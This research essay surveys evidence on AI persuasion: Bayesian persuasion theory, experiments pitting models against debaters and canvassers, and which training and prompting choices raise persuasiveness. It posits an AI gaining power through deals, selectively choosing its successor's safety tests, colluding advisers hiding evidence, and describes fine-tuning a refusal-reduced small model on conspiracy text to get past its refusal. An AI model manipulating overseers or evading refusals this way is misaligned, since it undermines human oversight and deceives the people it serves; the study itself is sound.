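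*Book Review*, the Traditions of Conflict blog's review of the book, accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. That seems right, because vigilance depends on cues that a persuader can supply. A listener who checks a source's past accuracy will trust an AI that has been accurate for a year. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers, sometimes towards true answers and sometimes false ones. It was more persuasive than paid human persuaders in both cases, and the persuasion affected how much the quiz takers earned.

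People also don't seem to be fully vigilant when talking with AI unless someone warns them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a model instructed to change their minds. Without a warning, participants moved about 8.4 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale. Some participants first read a short note explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The note reduced the shift by about 48% without significantly lowering general trust in AI. In one of the two experiments, also telling some participants which side the model would take made no clear difference.

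An explicit warning of a few sentences removed half of the effect, which is encouraging, but the other half remained. The topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so some of the remaining effect may have been a sensible response to good points, which vigilance isn't meant to prevent.

### Offers that are worth accepting

Binder thinks even the lower bound set by honest persuasion could be superhuman, because a careful listener has no reason to reject an offer that really is good. His main example is Lyndon Johnson, the future US president, who led the Senate Democrats in the 1950s. Before Johnson took the job, it brought plenty of blame and almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had both lost their Senate seats.

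Johnson noticed that the seniority system had left the 203 committee seats badly matched to what senators wanted. He persuaded senators to exchange seats, so that many got one they valued more and knew they owed it to him. He made similar deals with votes, campaign money and help for local projects. Although many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson, he accumulated immense power because he kept finding deals that suited them as well as himself.

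An AI could look for such deals on a much larger scale. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs of trading partners, and a group of 10,000 contains nearly 50 million, not counting deals among three or more people. Each success would also give the AI more information about what people want and lead more people to come to it for help. Binder adds that even people who don't want the AI to become so powerful have reason to accept, because refusing a good deal leaves them worse off and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting theirs.

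Lyndon Johnson is probably the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can persuade reliably, though only a partial one. He knew the Senate intimately and held a central position in it, but he lost the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination to John F. Kennedy. His trades also worked because senators expected him to be there the following year to return the favour. To make similar trades, an AI would need a record of keeping its promises and some means of keeping them.

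How high Binder's lower bound is depends on how many good deals people have overlooked. A large bureaucracy may have thousands, but there is no honest deal to offer a security guard who would lose a job and gain nothing by handing over a key. Economists also separate persuasion from incentives, though the difference hardly matters to someone worried about a power-seeking AI. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) counts only influence through information as persuasion. Telling a senator about a swap that already makes sense would qualify, but promising campaign money in return for a vote would not.

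### How far selective truth can move a rational listener

Binder's persuader gains by telling people the relevant truth, but a persuader can gain more by choosing which truths people learn. Economists have worked out exactly how much more in simple cases. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model, in which a sender wants a certain action and a receiver decides whether to take it. The receiver reasons perfectly, updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She knows what the sender wants and how the sender produced the evidence.

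In the paper's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully.

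If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The best choice for him is an investigation that is deliberately imprecise. Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent:

1. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants.
2. It also points to guilt for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40.
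3. The judge knows all this. When the result points to guilt, she reasons that 30 of the 60 people with that result are guilty, so the probability is exactly 50%, and she convicts.
4. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

No cleverer investigation could do better. The judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the 30% she started with, because if she could expect the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Let *q* be the share of cases in which she convicts. Her belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so

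0.3 ≥ 0.5 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* ≤ 0.6.

More generally, if the receiver starts with belief *p* and acts once her belief reaches a higher threshold *t*, the sender can get the desired action at most *p*/*t* of the time, so the limit falls as the threshold rises.

| Starting belief | Belief needed to act | Action under full disclosure | Most the sender can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
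| 30% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 95% | 60% | 63% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 2% |

Suppose an AI chooses the safety tests for its successor, and the developers start out 60% confident that the successor is safe. If they deploy at 75% confidence, selective testing can raise the chance of deployment from 60% to 80%. If they require 95% confidence, selective testing can raise that chance only to 63%. A demanding standard of proof therefore greatly limits what even a persuader with unlimited intelligence can achieve. Kamenica notes that the persuader could have planned any follow-up investigation from the start, so these limits already account for persistence.

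The judge is also no worse off than if the prosecutor had never appeared, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases, the same number as if she acquitted everyone. The harm falls on the 30 innocent defendants she convicts. A rational decision-maker can thus protect her own interests on average and still be led to harm others, if she sets her threshold for acting without enough regard for them.

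A person advised by an AI with different goals cannot expect to learn much from it. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies a human who has to guess a string of ones and zeros with advice from an AI that wants as many guesses of "one" as possible. If the digits are independent of each other, the human does no better with the advice than without it. Correlations between the digits allow some gain, but only up to a fixed multiple of what the human could achieve alone.

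### When lying helps, and where the bound fails

A prosecutor who could lie would win fewer than 60% of his cases against a rational judge. If he can announce "guilty" whatever the evidence, he always will, and the judge, who knows this, will ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same rational receiver, so lying cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%.

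A liar can still reach that ceiling if its false reports are mixed with honest ones. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses official reports that someone may secretly have altered. In the prosecutor's case, suppose a perfect laboratory tests every defendant, but a corrupt official replaces 3/7 of its reports (about 43%), chosen at random, with findings of guilt. All 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then receive a guilty report, and the judge convicts 60%, as before. If the official falsifies a larger share, a guilty report no longer makes guilt likely enough, and she stops convicting anyone. An adviser that is usually truthful can therefore tell a fair number of lies and still be believed, even by a listener who knows how often it lies.

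Several assumptions behind the bound fail with real people. Probably the most important is that the judge knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence. If the prosecutor picks a test that always points to guilt and the judge believes it is reliable, the judge will convict everyone. Someone who reads a convincing study rarely knows how many unconvincing ones the sender left out. Rules make the assumption more realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention medical trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance to publish in major journals, but there is no such register for the advice an AI gives an official in private.

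People also don't follow Bayes' rule, which can hurt the persuader as well as help. Suppose a stubborn judge starts out 30% sure of guilt, convicts at 50%, and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. She convicts only on evidence that would take a rational judge to 70%, so the prosecutor can get at most 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%, of the defendants convicted. A judge who moves one and a half times as far as she should would convict up to 69%. If Mercier is right that people are too hard to influence, many of them are like the stubborn judge. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) draws on a theoretical result that no single assumption about how people update yields the best strategy in every situation. A persuader would therefore have to work out how each target reasons, which would be easier after long acquaintance with a user.

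The model also holds fixed what the receiver wants and which possibilities she considers, but real persuaders try to change both. Linch counts influence on people's emotions, identity and attention as persuasion, and the 60% figure doesn't limit how far someone can change what a judge cares about. Tadepalli (2022) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?* whether the model could help people learn from persuasive AI. In the comments, the researcher Eric Neyman replied that the much bigger challenge is to make the AI tell the truth, which the model takes for granted. Charlie Steiner also commented that an AI's moves might cause a judge to do something other than Bayesian updating.

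The calculation therefore shows how much a persuader can achieve against a perfectly rational listener, which is quite a lot when the listener acts on modest confidence. It doesn't set a ceiling on persuasion in general. Current models can already persuade in this way to some degree. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models came closer to the theoretical optimum in choosing what to disclose, though their listeners were other language models, which, like people, are not perfectly rational.

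### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

All this assumes a single persuader. Suppose the court adds a defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can run tests of equal quality. The prosecutor's scheme leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt for 60 defendants, so any further test that clears even a few of them gains the lawyer some acquittals. The lawyer will keep testing as long as there is doubt to exploit, until the judge learns who is guilty and convicts only those 30%. For this to work, the lawyer has to want a different verdict from the prosecutor but doesn't have to be honest.

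Other models give similar results. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), persuaders compete to get the receiver to choose their proposal, and each reveals more as the number of competitors grows, approaching full disclosure. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver chooses only one persuader to deal with and still gets the full benefit of the information, as long as the persuaders are slightly unsure of each other's aims. A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, *Competition in Persuasion*, found that a single persuader behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted, and that two competing persuaders revealed more in total.

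These results make competition between AI systems look promising as a defence, but they depend on rivals having different aims, comparable abilities and access to the same listener. Two AI advisers that both aim to get the same unsafe system deployed have no reason to expose each other's selective evidence, and advisers built on the same underlying model could easily share that aim. A rival's correction may also come after an official has approved something irreversible, or never reach the official if one assistant filters what they read.

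Unequal ability is a problem even when both sides get a full hearing. If one side's AI moves opinion by eight points and the other's by six, the net shift is two points, enough to decide a close vote. Binder hopes that people might have a "guardian-angel AI" to compare competing offers and negotiate for them, but doubts that the contest would stay even. A slightly better AI finds better deals and can spend the proceeds on improving further.

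Competing arguments can also cancel out without bringing anyone closer to the truth. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested AI models as judges in legal disputes, suggests that a judge unable to evaluate two competing arguments will find them equally convincing. Such a judge is hard to persuade of anything, including what is true. If one AI warns a minister that a system is dangerous and another says it is safe, a minister who can't tell which argument is better will probably stick to the existing plan. That protects the public if the plan was to wait but endangers it if the plan was to deploy. Urging people to reason more carefully may not help. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) told language models to be very rational and calculate carefully, but the instruction did not make them able to do so.

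A rival AI that only advises the listener may need less ability than one that argues for the other side. Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people make decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal, and people made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time. When a second AI watched the conversation and privately warned them about manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4%. The second AI was a weaker model and could not see the first one's private reasoning. Some people would have made the same choice without persuasion, so 65.4% overstates the manipulator's influence, but the difference between the two figures is a fair measure of how much the warnings helped.

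When the first AI had no hidden goal, the warnings made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to choose the appropriate option. The warnings were least effective in the hiring task, where the drop in manipulation was 19 points and not statistically significant. The second AI too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses in that task for an attempt to steer the decision.

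## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

Theory doesn't settle how far AI can surpass human persuaders, but researchers can give both the same task and measure how much each sways people. In early experiments, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. By the spring of 2026, AI had outperformed every group of people recruited for the largest experiment, including champion debaters, though only in typed conversations between strangers.

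### The early contests

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a margin of error from about 0.05 less persuasive to 0.09 more persuasive. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, AI's average lead is half a point. A lead of much more than two points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

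The average covers very different experiments. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and five used the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In two of them, participants only rated how effective a message seemed, which is a poor guide to whether it changes minds. When Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences statistically, AI did about half a standard deviation better against people in conversations than in single messages. But they had only twelve results, and GPT-3 came out ahead of GPT-4 in the same calculation, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

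*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, shows how much the set-up mattered. Its 900 participants each debated another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, political affiliation and similar details. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant ending up in closer agreement by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64 of every 100 comparisons that were not ties. Without the details, it raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. The details did not measurably help human opponents.

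The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. Later results suggest that this limit was a serious handicap.

AI had a clearer lead in the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was promoting 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for paid human persuaders. Most of that lead came from questions where the persuader argued for a wrong answer, which quiz takers accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% from humans. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%.

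Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had good reason to stop listening to it.

Hölbling and colleagues included both of these experiments in their average, so the quiz and the debates are not independent confirmation of it.

### AI against champions and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders the best possible chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first three, each target discussed a British policy proposal by text with a partner who argued for it. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the targets whether their partner was a person or an AI.

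The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were prompted to supply plenty of information, the strategy that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found most effective in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
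| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour plus bonuses, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour plus bonuses, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour plus prizes, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Both effects are in points on a 0–100 scale, and the human effects are relative to the control group. AI's own effect was about 13 points.

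The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the topics by voting on which positions they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in the three skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

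Among people, these figures seem to support the sceptics' idea that extra talent in persuasion soon stops helping. The debaters beat the selected laypeople by only about one point, despite years of training and a free choice of topic, and individuals within each group differed little. The selected laypeople beat the random ones by two and a half points, but better pay and more practice may explain part of that. The human range was therefore narrow in this format, but AI was well outside it.

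Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, because an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments outperformed AI, and the best was four points behind. The researchers put the chance that another recruit of the same kind would beat AI below 0.1%. That estimate assumes that ability follows a bell curve fitted to these recruits, so it is weak evidence about someone like Bill Clinton, who would be unlikely to appear in a random sample of such people.

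AI also won over more of the people who began against the proposal, with 48% in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups with human persuaders. AI outperformed the human persuaders on all ten topics. Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the topic and among those who were less sympathetic at the start, although people who already agree have less room to move.

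### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

People might learn from the AI that beat them, as board-game players have. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

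After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 54% more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.) The debaters' own gain accounts for only about half of the drop in AI's lead, so this is weak evidence that coaching works.

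Limiting the AI to human speed and length made much more difference. Normally the AI answered within a second, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A version that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about as much tied with the coached debaters, to within about 1.7 points either way.

Although the slowed AI only tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who had prepared for many hours, it was still about twice as persuasive as random laypeople by the same figures. Forcing AI to communicate at human speed would remove its advantage over experts, but most persuaders are not experts and have not spent weeks preparing. Few real settings impose such a limit, and some call for long output, as when a minister asks an AI assistant to draft a 20-page briefing.

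### The number of claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they allow higher claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. The debaters made roughly three before coaching and between four and five afterwards.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 predicts about as much extra persuasion as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer clearly differed in persuasive effect. People's ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how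 much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each, but its scores for understanding and enjoyment fell by only half as much.

More claims could persuade people in several ways, and the data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

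However, this account doesn't easily explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters despite making more than twice as many claims. Either the extra claims counted for less in that comparison, or the debaters had some other strength that made up for making fewer. The researchers also randomized speed and length but not the number of claims, so the apparent effect of claim density might partly come from something else that changes when messages get longer.

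Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with changes of opinion, and people felt just as well informed after inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with the recipient's sense that the partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

This weakens the defence that Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance. People can check a claim against what they already know only if they know something about the subject. A person who faces 37 claims about asylum policy in a quarter of an hour has neither the knowledge nor the time to check them. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the finding doesn't mean that AI persuaders mostly lie. But a dishonest operator would lose little persuasive power by using a less accurate model.

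### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues provide firmer evidence that facts matter. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, they had chatbots try to win over voters before real elections. A chatbot became much less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, held about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and adapted its case to the participant's stated preferences. Unlike the people in Hackenburg's contests with debaters, these participants knew they were talking to an AI.

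On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to Science in Poland. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told The Star (*Studies*, 2025) that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day. He added that these were stated intentions, not actual votes.

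The difference between countries is probably due to how settled people's opinions were. Most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters would have had firm views. Rand told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign adverts.

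According to Waldron, the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The comparison slightly favours the chatbot, because a conversation takes longer than an advert and these voters were being paid. No human canvasser took part, so we can't tell from the study whether a volunteer with a good script would have done as well.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models made more false claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. Rand thinks they were reproducing a pattern in the online text they were trained on.

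### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's stated opinion is of limited use to anyone who needs them to act, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and ten causes, including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of mother pigs. The AI had instructions to get each person to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

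A conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The effect was weaker on a tedious task, in which participants could earn more money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks, and this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

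More surprisingly, the experiments found no clear link between changing people's opinions and getting them to act. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the AI persuader, made by combining different models and instructions. The versions that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures, and the correlation between the effects on opinions and signatures was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

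These correlations are very imprecise because they compare so few versions. A rough calculation for the eight strategies gives a margin of error from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link remains possible. Other evidence strengthens the case for separate mechanisms, though. In both experiments, the versions from which people said they learned most also changed opinions most, with correlations above 0.8, but how much people said they learned had no such relationship with signing. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions, yet they produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. They still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

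Hackenburg and colleagues found that the two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. This suggests that an AI or extremist group recruiting helpers may do better by finding sympathisers and asking them for something specific than by trying to convert opponents. Most experiments in the literature measure only opinions, so they may reveal little about who would act.

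### Raising money against professionals

The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 professional canvassers in the last of their four contests. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

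People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The headline that AI was "more than 3x" as effective comes from dividing these numbers. That ratio is imprecise because, with only 341 people in the control group, the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between AI and canvassers is much more certain, with a range of roughly 11 to 18 pence.

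A little of the AI's advantage came from getting more people to donate, and considerably more came from getting donors to give larger amounts. As instructed, it explained concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that had also increased petition signing. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging a donation that the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and helping people form a definite plan. These uniformly high ratings may just mean that people felt convinced, so we can't tell from them which of the seven increased donations.

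### What is left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again. About two-thirds of those from the three policy experiments responded, typically ten months after their conversation and always at least five months after it.

| | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

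About 14% of the AI's effect remained. The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, the donors got a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

Earlier follow-ups had stopped after a month or two. About a third of the effect on American voters in Lin and colleagues' study remained after a month, and about half did in a large British study, according to The Star. Together, these results suggest that the effect falls steeply at first, but that a small part of it can last for most of a year.

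That remainder helps answer the objection that participants in such studies just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since few people would still be doing so ten months later. It also counts against the idea that AI merely overwhelms people for a moment, because its effect should then have faded faster than that of human persuaders.

A campaign that talks to a voter once in January can therefore expect very little effect in November. It would have to talk to the voter again, and nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations over such a period. Fading does not undo what people do on the day they are persuaded, though, and the charity kept the money it received.

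### Paid volunteers, strangers and small stakes

All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so the experiments can't show whether people would start such a conversation unprompted or stay in it for 14 minutes. Field experiments address this problem directly. People who never sign up for online studies may also react differently. AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered.

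The format suited AI in other ways. Canvassers, who usually speak to people, had to type. The software also stopped anyone from pasting in text and human persuaders from writing a reply while they waited for their partner. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but without them a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could reply much faster. The conversations also didn't include a rival persuader.

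The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so they could not draw on friendship, reputation or a shared past. A doctor who has treated someone for years might well outperform both the debaters and the AI. The AI systems also started each conversation with no record of good advice. Trusted people and trusted AI are therefore both probably more persuasive than these experiments suggest, but the results don't show which is underestimated more.

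The stakes were low in all these experiments. Participants could sign a petition in a minute, and the most they could give to Save the Children was £1 they had received through the study. Changing their minds about electoral reform in a survey had no consequences for them, and nobody had to break a rule, betray a colleague or risk a job. An engineer who hands over a password or an officer who joins a coup has a great deal to lose. Resistance may rise steeply with how much people have to lose, though it may not if the request looks like routine work. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers test this by having an AI persuade real employees to commit sabotage.

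## Experiments on what makes AI more or less persuasive

The AI persuaders that beat debaters and canvassers were leading commercial models with carefully chosen instructions. A hostile group may have only a small free model, and a developer may want to make its own model less persuasive. What each can achieve depends on how much of a model's persuasive power comes from its size, training, instructions or knowledge of the listener.

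### Size, training, instructions and personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the most thorough evidence. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The table gives effects in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and modify.

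| What the researchers changed | Effect without it | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to emphasise facts, not just to persuade | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

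Model size had a steady but modest effect. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, so a developer would need nearly 30 times the computing power to match the gain from simply instructing a model to emphasise facts. Among commercial models, size hardly predicted persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger.

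The March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. The two are probably the same size and differ only in their post-training. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and the company may not have meant to make the model more persuasive. An ordinary product update can therefore increase persuasiveness more than any single change in the table.

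The researchers tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no clear difference (0.3 points). Second, they built a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which people had rated their views before and after. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

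Choosing among drafts helped open-weight models much more than commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's drafts are more alike, which leaves less to choose from. Burtell and Woodside list the ability to write many drafts among AI's strengths, but if that explanation is right, this advantage may already be shrinking for the best models.

The instructions that emphasised facts and evidence worked best of the eight sets tested. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques that human campaigners favour: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on an open exchange of personal experiences.

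Personal information added less than one point in every version the researchers tried, even when they trained the model to use it. This seems to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 was much more persuasive when it had a few details about its opponent. But their experiment was far smaller, and the *Science* study could detect an effect of half a point. Neither study tested an assistant like the one Amodei worries about, which would have years of private conversations to draw on.

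Conversation made a larger difference. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by 10.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, less than the half that The Star reported.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures are 26.1 and 15.2 points.

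### More claims, and more false ones

Most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers used a model with web access to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims when it had instructions to emphasise facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average set-up made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

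The data don't show that lying makes AI more persuasive. The number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one large open-weight model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This second test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests a simpler explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker claims. On this account, falsehoods are a side effect of making so many claims, and an operator with a good case could demand accuracy without losing much persuasive power. But the researchers chose political questions with arguments on both sides, so their results can't show what happens when the model has to defend something false.

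### What a small budget can buy

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from roughly 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as equal to or better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model. Models the size of Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop. Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

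That is true of the result, but the method required a large commercial model and a lot of data. The reward model, which chose the small model's words at every turn, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations with people whose change of mind they could measure. At an assumed £1.50 each, 56,283 conversations would cost about £84,000. A government, a party or a company could easily afford that, but a lone extremist probably could not. Someone could build a reward model from an open-weight model instead, though the experiments don't show how well it would work.

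Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried a cheaper method that needs no new conversations. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it further in stages:

1. They trained it on text from conspiracy websites, because it still declined to make a text more persuasive.
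2. They trained the result on a public collection of persuasive arguments.
3. They trained it again on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other.

They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Some read texts from one of the three stages, and others read texts by GPT-4 or neutral texts. Texts from the second stage moved readers' attitudes about 73% more than texts from the first, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage added almost nothing (0.03).

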